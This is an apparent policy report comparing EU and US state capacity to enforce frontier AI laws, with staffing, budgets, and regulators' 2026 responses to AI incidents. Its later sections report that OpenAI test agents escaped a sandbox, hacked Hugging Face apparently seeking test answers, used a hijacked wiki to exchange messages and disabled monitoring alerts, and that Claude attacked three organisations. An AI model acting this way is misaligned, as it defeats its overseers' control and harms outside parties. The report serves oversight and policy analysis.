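Anyone can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, but only to report AI systems that the Office supervises, such as a developer's own chatbot. The tool excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties of model providers, so a member of the public who believes that a company has ignored a systemic risk in its model cannot report it there.

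Companies that build products on someone else's model can report breaches of those articles through a separate channel. The European Commission opened it two days before enforcement began, according to *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). These companies may notice missing documentation quickly, because they need it for their own products, but they are less likely to know what happened during safety testing. They must identify themselves, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. The Commission promises confidentiality, but a business that depends on a model may still hesitate to accuse its supplier.

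The whistleblower tool is probably the most useful of the three for detecting hidden violations. People with a professional connection to a provider can report anonymously in any EU language and attach documents. A secure inbox lets the Office ask them follow-up questions without learning who they are, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. An employee could save investigators months of work by telling them which test result to request.

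The AI Office launched its whistleblower tool in November 2025, but people who report infringements of the AI Act are legally protected against retaliation only from 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. EU law may also do little for an engineer in San Francisco whose American employer finds out about a report. California's SB 53 protects some of those employees, but only for reports to American authorities or within the company.

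### How many people would be enough

Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units alone should have at least 200 staff. Those units had 71 staff in August 2026, a little over a third of that number, and the new posts for 2027 would bring the total to just over half. Pour Demain, a think tank, later recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, because the projected staff and budget appeared inadequate. Christoph cites this figure without the calculation behind it, so it is hard to judge how much it depends on the number of providers or on how often the Office evaluates a model.

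Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have also asked the Commission for 160 people by 2030 in an open letter, according to AI Founders. It compares this target with the 36 people in the evaluation unit, which would have to more than quadruple. If the target covers both the safety and compliance units, staff would grow from 71, an increase of only about 125 percent, and the 40 new posts would supply nearly half of the added staff.

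A second open letter, from Pour Demain and two other organisations, focused on what the staff should be able to do. Several politicians and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, joined it. The signatories noted that the Act's most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations, and asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check claims about matters such as computing power and test results (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). This capacity is a better test of the Office than headcount alone, because twenty people who can rerun a provider's experiments may worry the provider more than a hundred who can only read its report.

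Voss returned to the subject in autumn 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. He said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and the Commission's working methods were too slow for such fast-moving events. The criticism carries some weight because Voss is an ally of the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. In remarks that Uuk reports from around the same time, Virkkunen did not answer him directly, but she said the EU would keep enforcing its rules and called for closer cooperation between national AI safety organisations. She had given Müller a fuller defence in June, citing the safety unit's technical staff and the powers the Office would gain in August.

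The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, shows that a European government can hire faster. In August 2025 it had about 250 staff, about twice as many as the whole AI Office, and around 90 of them were technical. The institute can employ people of almost any nationality for many technical roles and pay more than the civil service normally does. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that its founders deliberately kept it free of much of the usual bureaucracy.

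The institute also started with more money than the AI Office, £100 million compared with €46.5 million, according to figures from the Centre for Future Generations cited by Transformer. The Office's €46.5 million was worth about $55 million at the time, roughly what OpenAI spent every 14 hours in 2025.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the Office because the British institute does not enforce a law. Its staff can concentrate on research and testing without preparing cases or defending fines in court. Unlike the AI Office, the institute also has no statutory power to make a company hand over a model.

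## Staff and technical expertise in the states

State attorneys general have far more lawyers than the AI Office, but apparently few people who can examine a frontier model. California asked for eight new posts to enforce SB 53, while the AI Office's safety and compliance units have 71 people. These figures understate California's capacity because its attorney general can move lawyers from other work to an important case, though technical staff are harder to find.

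### California's Department of Justice

California's attorney general heads the state's Department of Justice, which also runs crime laboratories, polices gun ownership and keeps criminal records. The governor proposed $1.3 billion and 6,093 positions for the department in 2026-27, including $691 million for legal services, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026). The department's final budget was $1.4 billion, according to the California Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026).

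Most of the department's lawyers have little to do with technology companies. Many defend state agencies in court or handle criminal appeals. The Division of Public Rights handles consumer cases. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists twelve sections in the division, including Consumer Protection, Antitrust and Corporate Fraud, but also Natural Resources and Police Practices. The agenda lists no separate privacy section and gives no headcount by section, so it is unclear how many consumer lawyers could work on a frontier case.

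The California Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers below Attorney General Rob Bonta: a senior assistant attorney general, two supervisors and five deputies. Some may work on the case only part of the time, and a complaint does not list investigators or paralegals. Even so, the number of lawyers on this one case equals the total number of posts, of all kinds, that the department requested for SB 53.

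### The cost of enforcing SB 53

The department first estimated the cost in August 2025, while the bill was before the legislature. It expected to need eight people in the Consumer Protection Section, plus outside consultants, at about $2 million a year, according to the California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The eight would be attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. The department said it could not do the work without extra money.

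An earlier version of California's SB 53 gave the attorney general more duties, including receiving incident reports and summaries of independent audits. Legislators then moved the incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services and dropped the audits. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Legislature's analysis of the amended bill, called the costs to the attorney general's department "unknown" because they depended on whether the attorney general brought any cases. It estimated that if the department hired enforcement staff, the cost would be at least in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

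The department still asked for almost exactly what it had first estimated. The governor's budget proposed eight permanent posts and $2.2 million for 2026-27, according to the California Assembly Budget Committee (2026). The staff would review whistleblower complaints, write an annual report on them and enforce the law. Without the incident reports, they should have more time for investigations than the original plan allowed, unless the department underestimated the work.

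The California Assembly Budget Committee's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* approved the request unchanged. The plan was only one chamber's position in the budget negotiations, and it doesn't show that the department has filled the posts.

The table compares the request with others from the same budget proposal. The Unfair Competition Law Fund holds money from penalties and settlements in earlier consumer cases.

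| Work | New posts | Cost in 2026-27 | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, Department of Justice | 8 | $2.2 million | General Fund |
| SB 53, Office of Emergency Services | 2 | $618,000 | General Fund |
| Labels on AI-generated content (AB 853) | 4 | $1.2 million | Unfair Competition Law Fund |
| Warning labels on social media (AB 56) | 2 | $595,000 | Unfair Competition Law Fund |
| Illegal online gambling | 3 | $1.1 million | Unfair Competition Law Fund |

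One or two serious cases at once seems a realistic load for the eight SB 53 staff. In its gambling request, the department expects two lawyers, a secretary and some consultants to litigate one or two cases at a time, each lasting around three years. At that rate, eight people could manage roughly three to five cases, but some of the SB 53 staff will be reading whistleblower complaints, and a case against a frontier developer would probably need more people than one against a gambling site.

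The same request gives an example of what can happen when there is too little money to enforce a law. The department said that illegal gambling sites had spread in California because a lack of funding had led to a lack of enforcement. It had an interest in saying so, since it was asking for money, but the explanation is plausible.

### Technologists and consultants

In autumn 2025, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, 2025). By February 2026 he was building an AI accountability programme (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). It is unclear how many technologists his office has since hired.

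When the department asked for staff to enforce AB 853, it said it lacked the legal and technical resources to evaluate AI disclosures and investigate deceptive AI practices at the scale the law required. Checking whether a platform detects labels on AI-generated images is much easier than judging whether a developer has properly tested a model for dangerous capabilities.

SB 69, a more ambitious bill that legislators considered in 2025, would have required the department to build its own AI expertise by recruiting or training legal and technical staff. The department estimated that it would need 28 people and $7 million a year, according to the California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *SB 69 (McNerney)* (2025). That is about three times the cost of the SB 53 team. The staff would have worked on AI questions throughout the department, including in criminal law, so only some would have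 been available for frontier cases.

For SB 53, the department plans to rely on outside consultants with "deep technical expertise", at an expected cost of $250,000. Its request for the social media law assumed that computer scientists would charge $500 to $1,000 an hour, or more. At those rates, $250,000 buys 250 to 500 hours, or roughly six to twelve weeks of one expert's time. In that time, the expert could review a safety report and suggest what to subpoena. A contested trial, with written reports and testimony, could easily use up the whole amount.

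The rates are competitive. A researcher who earns $1 million a year at an AI company and works 2,000 hours makes $500 an hour, the bottom of California's range. The state can therefore pay a specialist roughly the market rate for a few weeks, which the AI Office cannot do with its salaried staff. California still has to find specialists who do not work, or hope to work, for the company it is investigating.

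This shortage matters more in some cases than in others. A lawyer can establish without technical help that a developer never published a required report. The state needs someone who understands a test to show that a developer lied about it, but the most persuasive evidence may be an internal email, as it was in the Johnson & Johnson litigation. The shortage is most damaging before a case begins, when someone has to read a long technical document and notice that an important result is missing.

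### California's Office of Emergency Services

Under SB 53, developers send their incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which mainly handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. The office has about 1,900 posts, and the governor's budget proposed adding two for SB 53, at $618,000 a year. The Assembly approved the request in its plan. Legislative analysts had earlier suggested that the cost might reach the low millions of dollars.

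The new staff would set up one system for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents, and another for large developers to confidentially submit summaries of the risks from models they use internally. If the law covers five to eight large developers, as Brookings estimates, and each sends a summary every three months, the office will receive 20 to 32 a year. Two people can read that many, but judging whether a summary leaves out a serious danger is harder, and the law also requires the office to review incident reports and publish an annual report. The office oversees the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which could presumably help with an incident involving hacking but would be less useful if a model had given someone advice about a pathogen.

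Incident reports give the attorney general leads without an investigation. The reports go to another agency, however, so the two offices need to share them promptly. Developers can also lawfully choose not to report many failures, because the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow.

The reporting system may help attorneys general most when a developer fails to report an incident or reports it late. If journalists or a victim reveal an incident that clearly meets the definition, the attorney general can check whether the developer reported it on time, and proving that it did not takes little technical knowledge.

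### New York's office in the Department of Financial Services

New York's new office, which the law firm Davis Polk called "as-yet-unnamed", will do much of the routine supervision under the RAISE Act. It is unclear how many people it will employ and how many of them will have worked with AI models.

New York's office should at least have a more secure income than the team in California. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that developers pay fees towards the office's costs. The office will therefore not have to compete with schools and hospitals for all of its money. The companies could easily afford a well-staffed regulator. If the office cost $10 million a year and eight developers shared the bill equally, each would pay $1.25 million, less than 0.03 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue.

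Even with fees from developers, the office may not find technical staff, and the state may still limit how many people it can hire. The fees also appear to cover only the administration of the law, so the money for any lawsuit would presumably come from the attorney general's ordinary budget.

Examiners at the Department of Financial Services supervise banks and insurers, which involves reading a company's internal rules on risk and checking whether staff follow them. This experience is useful because much of the work on safety frameworks will be similar, but it is less helpful for judging whether a model could deceive the people testing it.

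The department can also use its rulemaking power to make up for a small staff. If the office required every developer to report the same facts in the same format, a few analysts could compare the companies and identify any with unusual answers.

Because the work is divided between two offices, the people who read the reports will not be the people who go to court, and a technical concern could be lost when one office refers it to the other. A financial regulator used to resolving problems privately with banks might also refer fewer cases than the attorney general would like.

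### Outside audits in Illinois

From 2028, the independent auditors whom Illinois requires large developers to hire will do part of the technical work. The attorney general would then have five to eight expert reports a year without having to employ the experts. It is unclear how many staff will read those reports.

An audit that found a breach of a developer's framework would give the attorney general much of what is needed to bring a case. The report would identify the promise and explain how the company had broken it, and the state could then subpoena the underlying records. Auditors also work inside the company with its cooperation, while an attorney general's expert may have to wait months for documents.

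California nearly adopted a similar system. The August 2025 version of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, with a summary sent to the attorney general within 30 days of each audit. It also set penalties of up to $10,000 for auditors who broke the rules. Legislators removed the audit requirement the following month.

California and New York may still benefit from the Illinois audits, because a developer will probably use much the same framework in all three states. If the published summary of an audit suggested a breach, their attorneys general could subpoena the full report.

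The audits can produce clean reports on weak frameworks. An auditor who wants the contract again next year has a reason to be lenient, even without a financial interest in the developer. The auditors will also have to recruit from the same small group of specialists as the AI Office and the developers.

### Joint investigations and outside law firms

Attorneys general often make up for small teams by investigating together. A few states typically draft the subpoenas and negotiate with the company, while the others contribute staff or money and decide later whether to join a settlement. Johnson & Johnson, for example, reached an agreement with 42 states over its implants while California pursued its own lawsuit.

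State attorneys general have recently worked together on many lawsuits. California filed more than 50 against the federal government in just over a year, most of them with other states, according to the Senate committee's agenda. The states could share drafts and divide up research in the same way for an AI case.

Joint investigations are especially useful for technical work because 20 states can use the same expert's analysis of a model, and together they could afford expertise that none would buy alone. But each state must still prove a violation of its own law, and most have no frontier AI law. Large groups also move slowly, and attorneys general from different parties may want different things from an AI company.

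States can also hire private law firms that take a share of the money recovered instead of an hourly fee. The firm pays for experts and document review, and absorbs those expenses if the case fails. States used such firms against the tobacco industry in the 1990s. In 2010, in litigation over lead paint, California's Supreme Court allowed the practice in public nuisance cases, provided government lawyers keep control of the case.

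These private firms may help with large consumer or nuisance cases, but they are unlikely to take on a dispute over a missing safety report. A firm that received 20 percent of a $1 million penalty under SB 53 would earn $200,000, less than California expects to spend on consultants, while 10 percent of a judgment the size of Johnson & Johnson's would be $30 million. The firms also have little financial reason to seek a court order that makes a developer safer but brings in no money.

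### Whistleblowers and the companies' own records

At least some of the eight requested staff would read the reports that employees send to the attorney general under SB 53. But in September 2025 legislators removed contractors from the law's protections against retaliation for whistleblowing. This could be a significant loss, because developers often pay outside specialists to test their models before release, and these specialists may know more about a dangerous result than most employees do.

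Without an insider, the attorney general depends heavily on what the company hands over. A subpoena is useful only if the lawyers writing it know roughly what to ask for, and a company can respond slowly or provide little of substance, as the complaint accuses OpenAI of doing. To persuade a judge to order more, the state's lawyers have to explain what is missing. A technologist who knows which logs and test records a developer normally keeps could make that argument much stronger, so even two or three such people might make a noticeable difference.

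### Competing priorities and elections

*California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Bonta calling scrutiny of the two companies "a top priority", but his office has several other priorities, some of them much larger.

The biggest competing demand on staff at California's Department of Justice is its litigation against the federal government. The department spent 92,212 hours and $20.4 million on this work in the year to June 2025, or about 50 people working full time. It expected to need $34 million the following year, some 15 times what it requested for SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. Part of the litigation falls to the Public Rights Division, which also handles consumer protection.

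Antitrust work is growing too. Eichelberger (2026) reported in *Calif. DOJ wants to add 16 limited-term positions to antitrust staff* that the department asked for 16 temporary posts for 2026-27 because federal enforcement had declined. That is twice as many as it wanted for SB 53. California's other AI laws, which cover companion chatbots, digital replicas of real people and the labelling of AI-generated content, also create competing work. Cease and colleagues note that the compliance dates for the state's AI laws run from 2026 to 2028, so the workload will keep rising.

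The department has less money from past cases to draw on than it used to. It uses 36 special funds, financed partly by enforcement actions, an official told legislators in a hearing transcribed by CalMatters. One of these, the Unfair Competition Law Fund, lent $280 million to the state's general budget over two years. The Senate committee's agenda projected that the fund's balance would fall from $216 million at the end of 2024-25 to $1.9 million in 2026-27. The state plans to repay the loans around 2027-28 but has no fixed deadline.

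The SB 53 posts do not rely on that fund, but the General Fund is also under strain. In a discussion of firearms spending, the Legislative Analyst's Office warned that the state's deficits "leave no capacity for new ongoing commitments". The eight posts are a new ongoing commitment. A new penalty could replenish the consumer fund, though a contested case may take years to produce one.

Elections add some uncertainty because a new attorney general can drop a predecessor's case or settle it cheaply, but the career lawyers usually stay. California's investigation of Johnson & Johnson began under Kamala Harris, continued under Xavier Becerra and ended in a final judgment under Bonta. All three were Democrats, so the case is weaker evidence of what would happen if the office changed parties. A specialist hired for an attorney general's personal AI programme may be more vulnerable to such a change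 than a deputy in the Consumer Protection Section, especially if the post has no permanent funding.

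## The first enforcement steps of 2026

By early December 2026, no frontier developer was known to have paid a penalty under the AI Act or a state frontier AI law. Regulators had begun to act, though, mostly because of a cyberattack that OpenAI's models carried out during a test in July. A February dispute over a coding model drew less attention, but it was the first public test of SB 53.

### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

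OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its safety framework. According to the Midas Project, the framework required extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour for any model at that level, and OpenAI released this one without them. If so, OpenAI violated SB 53 by breaching its own framework.

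OpenAI told Nolan, who reported the dispute, that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only for a model that combined strong hacking ability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work unsupervised for long periods. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy, and conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and has apparently not announced a case over the release since then.

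A case would have depended on the meaning of one passage in a document that OpenAI wrote and can rewrite. With perhaps one or two violations at issue, a small enforcement team could reasonably have decided not to pursue it. But developers may have learned that they can answer an accusation under SB 53 by pointing to loose drafting.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger thresholds, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. There is no evidence that SB 53 caused this, but removing promises from a framework reduces the number of commitments a company can violate.

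### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had broken into its systems. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. It ran the test in a sandbox, an environment that is supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, which believes they were looking for the answers to the test. KQED reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, and a more capable unreleased model.

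The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved some 700 AI agents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The intruders accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company stopped the attack itself and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

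Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. More incidents involving OpenAI's agents became public in the following weeks. In one, the agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages.

Regulators apparently discovered none of this themselves. DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that almost everything known about the main incident came from the company responsible for it. When KQED reported on the attack in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed failures to contain their models. Other developers may have had similar failures without disclosing them. If regulators pursue only the companies that disclose failures, they give the others a reason to stay silent, unless the law requires disclosure and someone enforces it.

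### Why SB 53 did not require a report

The attack on Hugging Face does not fit well within SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. OpenAI had clearly lost control of its models, but nobody died or was injured. The law lists a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight as one way a catastrophic risk could arise, but this attack did far too little damage to count.

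That leaves the law's clause on models that deceive their developer. The clause excludes an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and the exclusion appears nowhere else in the law. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not whether the models would deceive it. KQED's report that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running is therefore too broad.

The state could therefore argue that the exclusion did not apply, but it would still have to prove both deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk. A model that escapes through a technical flaw has not necessarily deceived anyone. KQED is probably right that OpenAI did not have to report the attack, mainly because nobody was hurt.

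A later discovery might fit the definition better. Boone writes that OpenAI reported in early October that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If they did so by deceiving the company, outside a test of that behaviour, the remaining question would be how much this increased catastrophic risk. Incident reports are not public, so it is unclear whether OpenAI sent the state one about this.

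State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers the law strong but that more work remains. Even without a duty to report the attack, OpenAI could owe penalties under SB 53 if it broke its framework or made false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. But to prove either, the state would need information about OpenAI's testing that an incident report might have supplied.

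### The AI Act's exemption for testing

The difficulty in the EU is that Article 2 of the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market or into service. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and MLex reports that lawyers and lawmakers are unsure how this applies to a model that escapes from a sandbox.

The Act defines real-world testing as the temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. This does not help the Commission much, because it suggests a planned trial. OpenAI planned to keep its models inside the sandbox, so it could argue that the escape was an accident during exempt research. On that reading, a company that deliberately tests a product in public has more duties than one whose models accidentally escape during an experiment.

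The Commission has several possible replies. GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe when it took part in the attack, so its provider had duties concerning that model. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The Commission also told MLex that internal use of a model, including the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market. One of the Act's recitals partly supports this reading, since it treats purely internal use as outside the market only if the use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights in the EU.

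The argument from GPT-5.6 Sol is probably the safest because it does not require an unusual reading of "market". But it works only when a released model is involved, so it would not cover an attack by unreleased models alone. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident under the Act, but that providers may not have to report future incidents.

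Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the Commission's plan to assess each incident separately was not enough for legal certainty. He said lawmakers would need to update the Act if the exemption does cover escaped models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that the Act cannot be read as creating "a regulatory black hole" for an agent operating in the real world. His view makes sense as policy, but a court asked to uphold a fine would want firmer support in the text.

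OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act, according to a report linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the company also filed a report about the German wiki incident, which happened in the spring, but that a Commission spokesperson would not say when it arrived. The filing date matters because Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

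OpenAI did not formally report another incident, known as RubyGems, but was in contact with the AI Office about it, as a spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The lack of a formal report was not necessarily a violation, because the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a provider has to report it.

Timing may also limit what the Commission can punish. The duties applied in July, but the Commission's power to fine model providers took effect on 2 August. A provider could object that a fine for July conduct would be retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case for fining failures that continued into August, such as an inadequate risk assessment left uncorrected, or a false answer to one of its requests.

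### California's investigation and lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September. He served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November, less than seven weeks later, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. In the Johnson & Johnson case, by comparison, the suit came more than three years after the agreement to pause the deadline for filing it.

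California Attorney General Bonta mainly accuses OpenAI of misleading people about its testing. In the complaint, he alleges that the company assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight. In the weeks before the attack, it allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's resources. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept running experiments despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

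The complaint describes targets besides Hugging Face, including databases of code that many applications rely on, informational websites, and foreign government databases with sensitive health information. A swarm of experimental agents also obtained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI.

OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports. The total is probably the most important fact any regulator has made public about these incidents. It shows that the Hugging Face case was not isolated, but it does not show how serious the incidents were, since a loss of control could range from a brief internal lapse to an attack on another company.

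According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. It handed over a few dozen redacted messages, which gave only high-level descriptions of selected incidents. OpenAI disputes the general picture, and its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI's response was adequate.

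Bonta could have asked a judge to enforce the subpoena and waited for the documents. Suing gives him access to discovery, but he had to make his allegations before seeing much of the evidence. The complaint rests, in the usual legal phrase, on "information and belief".

### The choice of older law

The first page of the complaint names only the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, and Bonta does not invoke SB 53 in his opening account of the case either. The penalties Xinhua describes come from the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly through the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices, and Bonta could ask to add claims after discovery.

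Bonta has good reasons to prefer the older law. He does not have to tie OpenAI's statements to catastrophic risk, and OpenAI cannot rely on SB 53's good-faith exception. The court can also order the company to change its practices, while SB 53's penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties.

Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, restitution of improperly obtained money, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and orders requiring OpenAI to stop its unlawful practices and abate the nuisance. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, about what OpenAI took in every 16 minutes in 2025. The penalty could be far higher if the court counted the people who read misleading statements. OpenAI lost $21 billion in 2025, so the surrender of profits may yield little unless the court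 can identify profits from a particular practice.

The court orders would therefore probably matter more than the money, but they are hard to get because a public nuisance must affect a community or a substantial number of people, and the attack at the centre of the case hit one company. Bonta argues that uncontrolled testing threatens anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer, and the other attacks support his argument.

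OpenAI could also argue that there is nothing left to fix. In August it said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. A similar argument helped Johnson & Johnson avoid an injunction. Bonta's best reply may be OpenAI's own research. Boone reports that Bonta cites a study in which the company found that more capable models are harder to supervise.

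OpenAI complains that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri said the company had published technical and independent reports on its models' behaviour and strengthened its safeguards since July. Sharing the problem with other labs is no defence to a claim of deception, but it could persuade a judge not to issue an order that restricts only OpenAI.

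### Florida and Alabama

Florida had sued OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state filed the case in Highlands County on 1 June, and that the complaint has ten counts and runs to more than 80 pages. The state alleges deceptive practices, public nuisance, negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation. It seeks civil penalties, damages, an injunction and the surrender of profits.

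The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI* describes allegations that ChatGPT encourages self-harm and violence, causes behavioural addiction and collects children's data without meaningful parental oversight. Courts have long experience of judging such harms to identifiable people. The case could affect how OpenAI designs and advertises ChatGPT, but is less likely to change how the company contains experimental models.

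Alabama opened an investigation in response to the July incidents, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026). The summary dates from August, so Alabama seems to have acted before California announced its own.

### The AI Office's requests for information

Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that by 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, it was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks. The first formal requests for information followed within weeks.

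Sources give different but compatible dates for those requests. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, gives Monday 24 August. Two days later, Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Some accounts give 1 September because the Commission confirmed the requests at its midday briefing that day, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

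More than 30 companies received requests, as reported, but most were apparently not asked about safety. Euractiv describes two sets of questions. One, about copyright, went to over 30 companies, including those that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. The other, about safety, went only to some developers of the most advanced models, since the Commission was already in close contact with others. Mätzler confirms that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on their duties under Article 55.

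The safety questions covered:

- how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, including by physical protection of their infrastructure
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

Virkkunen later told the Scientific Panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The August requests therefore touched on the problem behind the July attacks, but they were a general check on the industry, not an investigation of those attacks.

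The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request and risks a fine only if its answer is false or misleading. The Commission seems to be following a similar approach, because Euractiv writes that the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for not answering. Article 101 of the AI Act does not require a second request. The Commission may have chosen this step to build a stronger record for the Court of Justice, but it gives an uncooperative provider more time.

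The Commission turned to the attacks themselves in October. The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests after finding the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised by Constantin. Uuk reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor.

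By early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings to open in December or January. They suggested that the Commission might treat the attacks as failures of risk assessment during internal research, in which case it would have to address the testing exemption directly. Officially, the Commission said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

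### Brussels and California compared

The table counts the days from Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July.

| Step | European Commission | California attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| First known contact or inquiry | Talks by 31 July (day 15) | Investigation announced in September |
| First formal demand for information | 24 August (day 39), on general safety practices | 30 September (day 76), on the incidents |
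| First formal demand about the attacks | October | 30 September (day 76) |
| Formal case | None by 6 December (day 143); investigations reportedly in preparation | Lawsuit on 16 November (day 123) |
| Companies concerned | OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI |

The Commission made contact first, but California acted faster on the attacks themselves. California issued its subpoena at about the same time as the Commission's specific requests, or slightly earlier, and filed a case before the Commission had publicly opened one. This comparison somewhat overstates California's lead, because filing a lawsuit is an early step for an attorney general, whereas a Commission decision would itself impose the fine.

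The Commission's broader inquiry covers Anthropic's incidents as well as OpenAI's. Its questions to other advanced developers could also reveal weaknesses at companies that have disclosed nothing. That would leave companies that disclose incidents at less of a disadvantage, provided the AI Office checks the answers. As far as is publicly known, the Office has not yet used its power to evaluate a model in response to the attacks.

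California has published more than the Commission, including the 80 losses of control and its account of how OpenAI answered the subpoenas. The Commission may hold more detailed information, since it asked both companies for the number of incidents and received replies, but it has not published the replies. Disclosure can put pressure on a company before any ruling, especially if the company hopes to sell shares. But a provider may tell a regulator more if it expects its answers to stay confidential.

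The Commission can ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model and fine it for refusing. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, therefore slightly understated its powers when he told MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict a model's access to the European market and can at most impose fines. But withdrawal from the market would do little about the July attacks, in which the danger came from models inside OpenAI's own research systems, so the useful remedy would be safer testing. California has asked a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, while the Commission has so far only asked the company what it has changed.

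## Past fines and political pressure

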